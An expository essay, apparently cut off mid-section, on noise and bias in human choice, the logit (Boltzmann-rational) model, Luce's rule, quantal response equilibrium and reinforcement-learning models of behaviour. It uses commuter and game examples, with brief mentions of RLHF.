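# Steering noisy and inconsistent human behaviour: feedback, incentives and models of human preference

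## Noise, bias and steering: what the question means

Each morning a commuter chooses between taking the bus to her office and driving. The bus is cheaper, the car is usually faster, and overall the two are about equally good for her. Over twenty working days she takes the bus ten times and drives ten times, in no order that an observer could predict. Many people are similarly inconsistent when they face the same question more than once. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have each had to ask whether feedback, payments and rules can move such people toward better outcomes, and how much anyone can learn about what they want by watching what they choose.

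A person is inconsistent when she chooses differently on different occasions although her options have stayed the same. It is hard for an observer to check whether the options have stayed the same. In *Commute mode choice dynamics*, Chatterjee, Clark and Bartle asked workers at 24 employers around Bristol, England, which form of transport they had used on each day of one week in July 2014. Of the 1,469 people who gave usable answers, 70% had travelled the same way all week, while 22% had driven alone on some days and done something else on others. (Only 22 people combined driving alone with the bus and nothing else, so the commuter above is a simplification.) Among people who had worked at a second site that week, the odds of mixing driving alone with something else, rather than always driving alone, were about 1.8 times as high as among the rest. An analyst who did not know about the second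 site would have classed those people as inconsistent, although their options had changed.

### Noise and bias

Noise is scatter in judgements or choices that has no direction and shrinks when one averages many of them. Bias is error that leans one way and stays however many one averages. The difference is easiest to see in a judgement that has a right answer. Suppose that the commuter's drive always takes 35 minutes and that she guesses its length before leaving. Her guesses average 30 minutes, a bias of 5 minutes in the car's favour, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The two parts add up in squares:

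mean squared error = bias² + variance

For a single guess this gives 25 + 100 = 125, and the square root, about 11.2 minutes, is the typical size of her error. If she averages 100 independent guesses, the variance falls from 100 to 1 but the bias stays at 5 minutes, so the sum is 26 and the typical error is about 5.1 minutes. More guesses would bring the typical error closer to 5 minutes but never below it. Telling her that she guesses five minutes short on average would remove the bias but leave each guess about 10 minutes off. Averaging works this well only if the guesses are independent. If a radio bulletin pushed them all up or down together, averaging would not remove the variation it caused.

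The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who spent most of his career studying bias, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he suspected noise was the larger source of error in many situations. His example was an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same case, when the real figure was nearer 55%. This spread can be measured without knowing the correct price, but bias is harder to measure because it requires a true value for comparison. Kahneman was mostly concerned with differences between people who do the same job, whereas the commuter's own choices vary. But his point that noise is a statistical fact about many judgements, and that it makes no sense to blame noise for any single one, applies to her too.

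The formula is harder to apply when the commuter chooses a vehicle instead of guessing a time. Her choices over twenty mornings show scatter, but to tell whether they are also biased we need to know which option is better for her, and we can't check that with a stopwatch as we can a guessed time.

### The noisy-rational model

The simplest model for predicting travel choices leaves no room for random variation. The *Self Instructing Course in Disaggregate Mode Choice Modeling* (1986), written for American planners, begins with this model, in which each traveller values every option by its time and cost and takes the one with the highest value. In its worked example, a person earning $10,000 a year joins a carpool but switches to the bus when the bus journey shortens from an hour to 45 minutes. A person earning $40,000 drives in both cases. The model predicts the higher-valued option with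 certainty, whether the values are 2.1 and 2.0 or 100 and 2. The course then introduces a probabilistic version, because planners cannot predict real travellers' choices with certainty.

In the noisy-rational model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). With two options this becomes

P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of bus − value of car)))

When the rationality parameter, β, is 0, people choose at random. As β rises, they choose the best option more consistently, up to the point where they always choose it. Economists call this model logit choice, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model of human decision-making.

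If value is measured in dollars and the city takes one dollar off the commuter's bus fare, the bus becomes worth one dollar more to her than the car. Before the subsidy, she valued the two equally and took the bus 50% of the time whatever her β. With β at 1 per dollar, the formula now gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. With β at 0.2 per dollar, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.82), or 55%, and the city would have to pay her five dollars a ride to reach 73%. The table adds a second commuter, who values the car two dollars more than the bus.

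| β (per dollar) | Indifferent commuter: bus share after $1 subsidy | Prefers car by $2: bus share before | Prefers car by $2: bus share after $1 subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

A very noisy person barely responds to a subsidy. A very consistent person responds almost completely if the subsidy is large enough to change which option they prefer, and hardly at all otherwise. Some noise can therefore make a person easier to influence with a small payment.

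The formula can be derived in more than one way, and the differences matter later. Suppose that each morning chance adds a random amount to the value of each option (because of rain, a late night or an early meeting), and the commuter takes whichever is then higher. If these amounts follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, her choices follow the noisy-rational model exactly. The variance formula in *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a chapter on travel forecasting, implies that they have a standard deviation of about $1.28 per option when β is 1, and about $6.41 when β is 0.2. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula differently. If we know only how much reward a person gets on average, the noisy-rational distribution is the one that adds no further assumption about how she chooses.

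On the Gumbel account, the commuter who still drives on 27% of mornings after the subsidy may not be making a mistake, because the car was worth more to her on those mornings. If instead the subsidised bus is a dollar better every day and she sometimes fails to take it, her driving costs her an average of 27 cents a morning, though her record of choices looks the same in both cases.

β also has limits as a measure of a person. It enters the formula only as a multiplier of value, so a bus share of 73% fits a one-dollar advantage with β at 1 as well as a five-dollar advantage with β at 0.2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that nobody can identify β without a known reward to calibrate it against; a fare cut of known size can play that part. Nor does β seem to stay put. *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice Rationality Across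 Different Contexts* (2025), which used smartphone location records from Tokyo, found that rail passengers chose their routes more predictably off-peak than at peak hours. Its explanation is that peak travellers may give up the cheapest route to get a seat or to be sure of arriving on time. A model with no term for seats would count that as noise.

Finally, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning. It describes how far someone falls short of the best choice. Explaining how she improves requires an added assumption, for instance that her estimates of the options grow more accurate over time.

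### Steering, and what counts as better

Steering means changing how often people choose an option by changing the rewards, prices, rules or feedback they face. The one-dollar subsidy raises the commuter's expected bus mornings from ten in twenty to about fifteen if β is 1, and to eleven if β is 0.2, but no one can identify which particular rides it caused. She couldn't detect the smaller shift from her own diary, because chance alone moves a count of ten by about two in either direction. Distinguishing a change from 50% to 55% from chance variation would take roughly 800 mornings before the subsidy and 800 after it began.

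For this reason the evidence comes mostly from groups. Chizeck and Mbonu (2025), in *The Role of the Fare in Welfare*, randomly assigned 9,544 low-income households in one American county to no discount, half-price or free public transport for 16 to 19 months. Free fares raised the number of trips by 43%, which does not mean that 43% of people changed their habits. Individual change also tends to be partial. Between one three-monthly survey and the next, 13% of the Bristol workers who had always driven alone began to use other transport as well, and only 3% stopped driving alone altogether. Heinen and Chatterjee (2015), in *The same mode again?*, suggest that transport policy should aim for this kind of shift in how much people use the bus, car and bicycle, instead of trying to replace one with another.

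Whether a shift is an improvement depends on the yardstick, and three are in common use.

One is the payoff the person receives, in money, time, or the comfort and pain she feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of an outcome, from decision utility, the weight the outcome carries in a choice. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time and is indifferent between the toasters the next morning, so nobody could tell from his choices that one of them hurts. People with normal memories can go wrong too. The paper describes a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients in which doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable and added to the total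 discomfort, yet those patients rated the whole procedure better afterwards because it ended more gently.

Another yardstick is the person's own considered judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends it as the test for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. The test works well when someone already has a goal. If the commuter resolves on Sunday to take the bus all week and forgets by Tuesday, a reminder makes her better off by her own judgement. The test is less decisive when the nudge shapes that judgement. Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, who would be equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan, depending on which was the default. Since she would approve of either afterwards, her judgement doesn't show which default is better. He accepts that such cases require looking at welfare directly, but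 maintains that the test still excludes nudges that people come to dislike. The economist Robert Sugden objects that Sunstein and his co-author Richard Thaler switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves", and that their case would have been less persuasive had they kept to one. Sugden thinks the self-control reading covers few situations and the reading based on hidden "true" preferences is plainly paternalistic. Sunstein embraces a mild paternalism about means, so Mary's case is a bigger problem for him than the charge of paternalism.

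Behaviour can also be judged against the designer's goal, which need not involve the person's interests at all. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a contest in which people choose 100 times between two options, each of which gives a reward on exactly 25 trials. The contestants decide when the rewards fall, and compete to push choices of one option as far above 50% as they can. Under a schedule fixed in advance, a person who always picked the favoured option would give the designer a perfect score and collect 25 rewards, the same number she would get by always picking the other.

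An intervention can succeed by one measure and fail by another outside the laboratory too. In *Individual Mobility and Public Transport Subsidies*, Andor, Flintz and Vance gave a free one-month ticket to about half of some 420 participants, whom they had recruited with car users in mind. Ticket holders made about two more public transport trips that month but drove no less, and the increase in trips was gone a month after the ticket expired. The ticket gave participants some free travel but would not have helped a city that wanted fewer cars on the road.

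### Four views of the commuter

One view is that the commuter has stable preferences and her choices vary randomly around them, so price changes shift how often she picks each option by predictable amounts, and her choices taken together reveal what she values. Another view treats the variation as useful. By trying both options she experiences the consequences of each, and reinforcement (the process by which an action followed by a reward becomes more likely) can then lead her to choose the more rewarding one more often. Some economists think the outcome depends much less on her, because well-designed rules and payments can produce good results even when people are barely rational. A fourth view, which conflicts with all three, is that her errors are systematic and her preferences partly unsettled. If so, averaging her choices does not remove the errors, and whoever steers her also helps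 decide what she wants.

The disagreement covers four questions. The first is how much of human inconsistency is random, since averaging removes only that part. The second is whether feedback makes people's choices better or merely different. The third is whether a designer who controls the rewards can reliably steer real people. The fourth is how much harm a wrong assumption about human rationality does when developers train AI systems on human choices. One example of such training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the system learns from a reward estimated from people's comparisons of its outputs.

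## The view that choices scatter around stable preferences

A commuter may take the bus on ten mornings out of twenty without changing her mind. On this view, the values she places on the bus and the car stay fixed, and only the random amounts added to them vary from morning to morning. Psychologists and economists have developed this idea since the 1920s. Surprisingly, it implies that an observer learns more about what she wants from inconsistent choices than from perfectly consistent ones.

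### From handwriting to railways

Louis Thurstone (1927) observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person who compares the same two things, such as weights, shades of grey or specimens of handwriting, gives different answers on different occasions. He supposed that each thing makes an impression that fluctuates around its most common level, and that the person prefers whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often the person prefers one to the other then shows how far apart those levels are. In the simplest version of the law, all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Two specimens are then one standard deviation apart if the person prefers the first 76% of the time, and two standard deviations apart if the person prefers it 92% of the time.

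The method works even when there is no right answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that his proportions measure how often judgements agree, whether or not they can be called correct. He could therefore apply the law to opinions on public issues as well as to weights, and others could apply it to preferences.

In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, a condition on choices themselves that makes no reference to hidden impressions. It implies that every option has a strength, and that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on offer. The odds between two options then stay the same whatever else is available. If the commuter chooses the bus over the car by 2 to 1, and the car over a bicycle by 3 to 1, she must choose the bus over the bicycle by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Thurstone's law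 gives 87%. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, reports that Luce published a table of such near-matches, and that a large body of paired comparisons from 1969 fits both theories very well. Choices between pairs therefore support the general picture of value plus noise but are weak evidence about the exact shape of the noise.

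According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), psychologists had treated a person's choice as random in itself, whereas the economist Daniel McFadden assumed that each person picks the best option with certainty. Choices look random in his account because the analyst cannot see everything that matters to each traveller. McFadden built this idea into a statistical model in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972, published 1974). Because the value of each option in the model depends on measurable things such as travel time and cost, the model can forecast demand for an option that nobody has tried yet.

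McFadden tested it on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then being built around San Francisco. He recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all work trips. His team surveyed residents before it opened and forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He said the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses. The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because this was a single forecast whose errors offset each other. The forecast was still far more accurate than the official one. McFadden also accepts that people pursue their interests less consistently than the theory assumes, but he argues that they learn rules of thumb that stop them from straying far, so the forecasts are often approximately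 right anyway.

### Deriving the noisy-rational model

V denotes an option's fixed value. The crucial assumption is that the random amounts are independent across options and mornings and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, in which an amount is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). Yellott gives a short proof, which he credits to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley, that choices then follow Luce's rule. The proof is easiest to follow as a race between alarm clocks.

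1. A Gumbel amount can be written as −(1/β) × ln T, where T is the waiting time for a clock that rings at random, once a minute on average.
2. The option with the highest V − (1/β) × ln T is also the option with the lowest T / exp(βV), because multiplying by β, taking exponentials and turning the fraction upside down reverses the order exactly once.
3. T / exp(βV) is the waiting time for a faster or slower clock, one that rings exp(βV) times a minute on average. Choosing the best option on a given morning therefore amounts to seeing which clock rings first.
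4. The chance that a particular clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

This gives the noisy-rational model for any number of options:

P(option i) = exp(βVᵢ) / sum of exp(βVⱼ) over all options j

If the bus is worth one dollar more than the car and β is 1 per dollar, the bus clock runs 2.72 times as fast as the car clock and rings first 73% of the time.

Yellott gives two reasons to assume that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. First, he proves that only the Gumbel reproduces Luce's rule when people choose among three options as well as between two. For choices between two options alone, other distributions lead to the same formula. Second, he shows that the Gumbel follows from a modest condition. Suppose someone may take one drink, first from a coffee, a tea and a milk, and then from five identical cups of each. If the chance that she takes a coffee should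 stay the same however many cups there are of each, provided the numbers are equal, then independent and identically distributed noise must be Gumbel.

The formula is also used well beyond travel. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that every logistic regression on choices between distinct options assumes it, and that neuroscientists routinely use it under the name softmax.

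### Why payments work on inconsistent people

If the bus fare falls by a dollar and everything else about each morning, such as rain or an early meeting, stays the same, the commuter switches from car to bus on mornings when the car was ahead by less than a dollar. On all other mornings she chooses as before. The bus's share therefore rises by exactly the share of mornings on which she switches, and with Gumbel noise there are always some mornings like that.

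The argument works for any distribution of noise, as long as the fare cut leaves the random amounts and the value of the car alone. It doesn't require the commuter to learn anything or even to notice that her habits have shifted. The noisy-rational model adds a figure for the size of the effect. For a small change in value,

change in P(bus) ≈ β × P(bus) × (1 − P(bus)) × change in value

With β at 1 per dollar, a ten-cent fare cut raises the share of mornings on which someone takes the bus by about 2.5 percentage points if they already take it half the time, but by only about one point if they take it on 12% of mornings. If β is the same for everyone, the people whose choices look least settled respond most to a small payment.

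### How noise reveals strength of preference

Dividing P(bus) by P(car) and taking the logarithm turns the model into a straight line:

ln(P(bus) / P(car)) = β × (value of bus − value of car)

The left side is the log-odds, which an observer can estimate by counting choices. If a commuter takes the bus on 40% of mornings, and on 45% after a one-dollar fare cut, her log-odds rise from −0.41 to −0.20, so β is about 0.2 per dollar. The initial log-odds of −0.41 then mean that the car was worth about two dollars more to her than the bus. Without a price change, the observer can still compare the differences in value between options. If she chooses the bus over the car 73% of the time and over a bicycle 95% of the time, the log-odds are 1.0 and 2.9. If β is the same in both comparisons, the bus's advantage over the bicycle is about three times its advantage over the car.

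Suppose a neighbour drives every morning, both before and after the fare cut. The observer learns that he values the car at least a dollar more than the bus, but the gap could be two dollars or two hundred. To measure it, the city would have to keep raising the subsidy until he switched. Perfectly consistent choices from a fixed set of options therefore reveal only the order of someone's preferences, while noisy choices also reveal how strong they are. Developers who use RLHF rely on this noise to infer how strongly people prefer one option to another.

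The measurement is most precise when people choose the two options about equally often. Thurstone warned that an observed proportion of 99% is less reliable than one of 55% and should carry less weight. With 100 choices, a 55–45 split gives the log-odds to within about 0.2, but a 99–1 split gives them only to within about 1, because one more or one fewer exception to a 99–1 split changes the estimate so much.

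In McFadden's version, the scatter lies between people. If 73% of a city's workers take the bus, the log-odds of 1 measure the average advantage of the bus relative to the spread of tastes in the city. We can't infer from them that any individual prefers the bus only mildly.

### Noisy players in a game

So far the commuter's payoff has depended only on her own choice. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the model to situations in which people's payoffs depend on each other's choices. Each player chooses noisily, favouring options with higher expected payoffs, and expects the others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium these expectations are correct, so each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the other players' actual choice probabilities.

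Suppose Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins $4 if both show heads and $1 if both show tails. Ben wins $1 if the sides differ. (*Doing statistical game theory*, a guide to fitting such models, notes that McKelvey and Palfrey used a lopsided coin game like this from an earlier experiment by Jack Ochs.) In the standard theory of consistent players, both settle on a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy. Ben has to show heads 20% of the time so that heads and tails pay Ann equally on average. Ann has to show heads 50% of the time so that they pay Ben equally. Oddly, her 50% would be the same if her prize for matching heads were $1 or $40.

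With noisy players, the two probabilities have to satisfy two equations at once:

P(Ann heads) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (5 × P(Ben heads) − 1)))

P(Ben heads) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − 2 × P(Ann heads))))

β multiplies the expected payoff from heads minus the expected payoff from tails. In the solution at β = 1, Ann shows heads 72% of the time and Ben shows heads 39% of the time. Given Ben's 39%, heads pays Ann $1.56 on average and tails pays her $0.61, and with this difference of $0.95 she shows heads 72% of the time. Given Ann's 72%, heads pays Ben $0.28 on average and tails pays him $0.72, so he shows heads 39% of the time.

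| β (per dollar) | Ann shows heads | Ben shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| No noise (Nash) | 50% | 20% |

If Ann's prize for matching heads were only $1, both players would show heads half the time at every β. Raising the prize to $4 increases her share of heads to 72% when β is 1. Her share peaks at about 73% when β is near 1.4, then falls back toward 50% as β grows. The incentive changes Ann's behaviour only because the players are noisy. Ben's reaction cancels part of the incentive's effect. If he had stayed at 50%, Ann would have shown heads 82% of the time when β is 1.

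McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the noise vanishes, play of this kind approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that in nearly all games it approaches a single one even where several exist. They also fitted the model to data from a range of experiments. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that a good fit may mean very little. They showed that an analyst who can choose the noise distribution can make the theory match any behaviour in any game of this form, even under strong restrictions on that choice. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replies that the theory rules out a great deal once players' responses have to meet four simple conditions, one of which is that a player chooses better-paying options more often. Ann's game is an example. Under these conditions, she could show heads less than half the time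 only if Ben showed heads less than 20% of the time, but if Ann mostly showed tails, Ben would mostly show heads. If experimenters found Ann showing heads 40% of the time, no value of β would make the model fit. A good fit is evidence for stable values plus noise only when the analyst has fixed the form of the noise beforehand.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to Luce's rule in 1960. His example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony, to which he added the same symphony under a different conductor. Economists usually teach a version about buses. Half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue and changes nothing else. Luce's rule keeps the odds between car and red bus at 1 to 1 and gives the blue bus the same share as the red one, so the car, the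 red bus and the blue bus each get a third. The rule therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus because some buses changed colour. A sensible forecast would leave the car at 50% and give each bus 25%.

In the race between clocks, adding the blue bus adds a second bus clock, so buses have two chances to ring first instead of one. The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent, when rain or a late start that makes the red bus less attractive has the same effect on the blue one. Yellott's coffee example avoids this problem only because the tea and milk are multiplied along with the coffee. In practice, a new railway may draw more of its passengers from buses than from cars. A forecaster who used Luce's rule would then predict too many remaining bus passengers, as McFadden's team did for BART.

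One repair, the nested logit model, groups similar options together. The commuter in effect chooses between car and bus, then between red and blue, and each stage has its own β. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, works out the result for two equally good buses that are each worth as much as the car:

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^r)

Here r is β for the choice between car and bus divided by β for the choice between the two buses. When r is 1, the buses share no noise and the car's share is a third, as in Luce's rule. When r is 0.5, the car's share is 41%, and it approaches 50% as r approaches 0. EPFL's *Nested logit models* stresses that analysts have to estimate r from data. They also have to decide which options belong together. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) avoids that decision by letting the random amounts be correlated directly, but it requires more computation.

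Mixed logit keeps each person's noise independent but lets tastes differ between people. Suppose β is 1 per dollar, half the commuters value the car at four dollars more than the bus, and the other half do the reverse. The car's share starts at 50%. After the repainting, it is 96% among those who prefer the car and 1% among those who prefer the bus, or 49% overall, close to the sensible answer. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, McFadden and Kenneth Train proved that such mixtures can approximate any well-behaved model of value plus noise as closely as one likes.

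In the same example, the effect of a subsidy depends on where the scatter comes from. In this divided city, a one-dollar subsidy would raise the bus share from 50% to 52%. An analyst who saw only the 50% share might conclude that everyone is indifferent and predict a rise to 73%. Watching each commuter for several weeks would expose the mistake, because almost every one of them would take the same transport nearly every day.

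Even mixed logit cannot fit every pattern of choice. Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2* points out that it still satisfies regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. As with the fare cut, the commuter may switch to the new option on any given morning, but adding it cannot move her from the car to the old bus. If people chose the red bus more often after a slower, more expensive bus was added, the view that they have fixed values plus noise would be wrong about them, whatever the distribution of the noise.

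## The view that reward turns varied behaviour into better behaviour

So far, a fare cut has worked on the commuter because she already assigns values to the bus and the car. Psychologists who studied animal learning assumed less. Suppose she has no settled values and merely tends to repeat what turned out well. If her bus rides go better than her drives, she will take the bus more often over time, without having to predict how a ride will go or understand why it went well. But she has to try both, so her inconsistency makes the improvement possible.

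The American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested this idea in the 1890s. He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and he put food outside. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to open the box. Over later trials it gradually dropped the useless movements. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial and 7 seconds on its 24th. Thorndike argued that a cat that understood how the box opened would have improved suddenly, but most of his cats improved gradually.

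Thorndike generalised the result as the law of effect. In his 1911 wording, reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

### Shaping and selection

The law of effect explains how something an animal already does becomes more common. A trainer may want something the animal has never done. B. F. Skinner's answer was shaping, which means rewarding successively closer approximations to the target behaviour. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he explained how to teach a hungry pigeon to peck a spot on the wall of its cage:

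1. The trainer gives the bird food whenever it turns slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the cage. The bird soon turns that way more often.
2. The trainer then withholds food until the bird also moves toward the spot.
3. Once the bird does this regularly, the trainer rewards only positions closer and closer to the spot.
4. When the bird is standing near the spot, it has to move its head forward to get food.
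5. Finally, the trainer gives food only when the beak touches the spot.

Skinner reported that this usually takes two or three minutes with a bird that is used to the food tray. The bird's movements vary, and some come closer to the target than others. Rewarding those makes them typical, and the bird's movements then vary around this new centre, so some come closer still. If the pigeon always moved in the same way, the trainer would never see a better movement to reward. If the trainer raised the standard too quickly, the bird would get no food and might stop trying.

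In "The Experimental Analysis of Behavior" (American Scientist, 1957), Skinner recalled that people had once regarded unpredictability as the mark of a living thing. He compared novel behaviour to genetic mutation, because consequences preserve some variants and eliminate others. In "Selection by Consequences" (1981), he argued that this kind of causation, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the result, operates on species through natural selection, on individuals through reinforcement, and on cultures through the effects of their practices on the group.

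The psychologist Donald Campbell (1960) extended the argument to human thought, including creative thought. He claimed that all real gains in knowledge depend on blind variation and selective retention. This requires a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Blind variation, in his sense, need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind because its direction doesn't depend on where the aircraft is.

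One objection is that people rarely try things blindly. The commuter has tried the bus and the car, but she has never tried walking twenty miles to work, because she can tell in advance that it would be a bad idea. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues that such expectations come from earlier trial and error, retained in memory. That may be true, but it still means that an adult choosing today relies on more than blind trial. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute has lasted half a century because neither side defined blindness. He describes each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness, so blindness can be a matter of degree.

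Gabora (2013) raises a deeper objection. When an artist makes a series of sketches, each one changes the criteria by which the artist judges the next, so there is no constant test to select among them. The same difficulty would arise for the commuter if riding the bus changed what she wanted from a journey. The argument from selection is strongest when an action's consequences and the person's response to them both stay roughly the same.

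### The linear learning rule

In the 1950s, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller turned the law of effect into a mathematical model, which the economist John Cross later applied to economic behaviour. In the version used here, rewards are numbers between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the commuter takes the bus on a given morning, r the reward from a bus ride and s the reward from driving. After a bus ride,

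new p = p + r × (1 − p)

and after a drive,

new p = p − s × p

A bus ride with a reward of 0.2 therefore moves her p a fifth of the way from its present value to 1. Each drive also makes driving more likely, even if driving is less rewarding. On average, p can rise only because a bus ride reinforces taking the bus more strongly than a drive reinforces driving.

To find the average change, multiply each change by the chance that it happens. She takes the bus with probability p, which raises p by r(1 − p). She drives with probability 1 − p, which lowers p by sp. Together,

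expected change in p = p × r(1 − p) − (1 − p) × sp = p(1 − p)(r − s)

With r at 0.2 and s at 0.1, a commuter who takes the bus half the time gains 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, on an average morning. If she takes it on only 1% of mornings, she gains 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.00099, or about a tenth of a point. The bus has the same advantage in both cases, but she improves about 25 times more slowly in the second because she rarely takes it.

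| Chance of taking the bus | Expected change per morning | Chance that she never takes the bus again |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 36% |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 90% |

The last column follows from the same rule. Each drive reduces p by a tenth, making the bus less likely the next morning. The law of effect can therefore entrench the worse habit. A commuter who starts at 1% has a nine-in-ten chance of driving for ever, even though the bus would reward her twice as much.

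The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single choice if a bus ride counts as 1 and a drive as 0. Her average reward, pr + (1 − p)s, rises on average by p(1 − p)(r − s)² each morning, which is the variance of her rewards at that point. Variance only added to the error in the formula for judgement errors, but under this rule, more variance in her rewards means faster improvement.

The same factor appeared in the effect of a small fare cut under the noisy-rational model, but the fare cut caused a single shift from one stable share to another. A difference in reward keeps pushing p up every morning until her choice hardly varies.

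### The same equation in evolution

Biologists use an equation called replicator dynamics to describe how natural selection changes a population. The share of each type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. If a fraction p of a population has payoff r and the rest has payoff s, the fraction changes by

p × (r − (pr + (1 − p)s)) = p(1 − p)(r − s)

This is the commuter's expected change, with types of animal in place of types of journey. Borgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved the connection for games, where each player's rewards depend on what the others do. As the learning steps become smaller and more frequent, the behaviour of players who follow the Bush–Mosteller rule converges to what the replicator equation describes, so Skinner's comparison with natural selection is exact in this limit.

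The link holds for more than one learning rule. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, looked for rules that guarantee improvement from one period to the next when the learner knows little about the environment. They found a large variety, all related to replicator dynamics.

In the small-step limit, the log-odds of taking the bus rise by r − s each morning. If the commuter starts at 50%, then after t mornings

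P(bus) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (r − s)))

This is the noisy-rational model with the number of mornings in place of β. With a difference of 0.1, the bus share reaches 73% after ten mornings and 99% after 46. She has only repeated what was rewarding, but an observer who fitted the noisy-rational model each month would see β rise and might conclude that she was weighing her options more carefully.

Steps of 0.1 or 0.2 are too large for this smooth curve to describe any one person reliably, as the table shows. If both rewards were a hundredth of their size, the chance that a commuter at 1% never takes the bus again would fall from 90% to about 1 in 20,000. But she would typically need some 4,600 mornings, or about 18 years of working days, to get from 1% to 50%. Slower learning therefore reduces the risk of settling on the worse option after a few unrepresentative mornings, but it may take longer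 than the rest of a person's working life to find the better one.

*On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) describes a related problem in three other models of learning and evolution. All three approach the replicator equation as their steps shrink, but with steps of finite size they can behave drastically differently, even in very simple games.

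A designer might overcome the lack of variation by getting the habitual driver to try the bus. Andor, Flintz and Vance did this by handing out free monthly tickets, but the extra trips did not last. Under the linear rule, the most likely explanation is that the bus was no more rewarding than the car once people had to pay for it again. A trial period helps only if the new option is better under the conditions that apply after the trial.

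### How well reinforcement predicts play

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev tested whether such a simple mechanism could account for people's behaviour in games. In their model, presented in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995), each option has a propensity, and the chance of choosing it is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities. Choosing an option adds its payoff to its propensity. If the commuter starts with propensities of 5 for the bus and 5 for the car and earns 2 from a bus ride, her chance of taking the bus rises to 7/12, or 58%. Years later, when both propensities have grown to 50, the same ride would raise it only to 52/102, or 51%. Behaviour therefore changes quickly at first and slowly later, as psychologists had observed in many kinds of learning. Under the Bush–Mosteller rule, learning need not slow with experience.

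Roth and Erev applied the model to data from earlier experiments, in which people played a game ten times against changing opponents. In the ultimatum game, a proposer demands a share of 1,000 tokens, and a responder either accepts the rest or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. In the market game, buyers (nine in most sessions) bid for an object worth the same to each of them, and the seller can accept the highest bid. In both games, one side should take nearly everything if all players care only about money and anticipate each other's moves.

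By the tenth round of the market game, between almost 40% and over 70% of bids were at the highest feasible price, depending on the country. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the first round was 500 tokens in all four countries. After ten rounds it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but had risen to 600 in Israel and to 550 and 600 in Japan.

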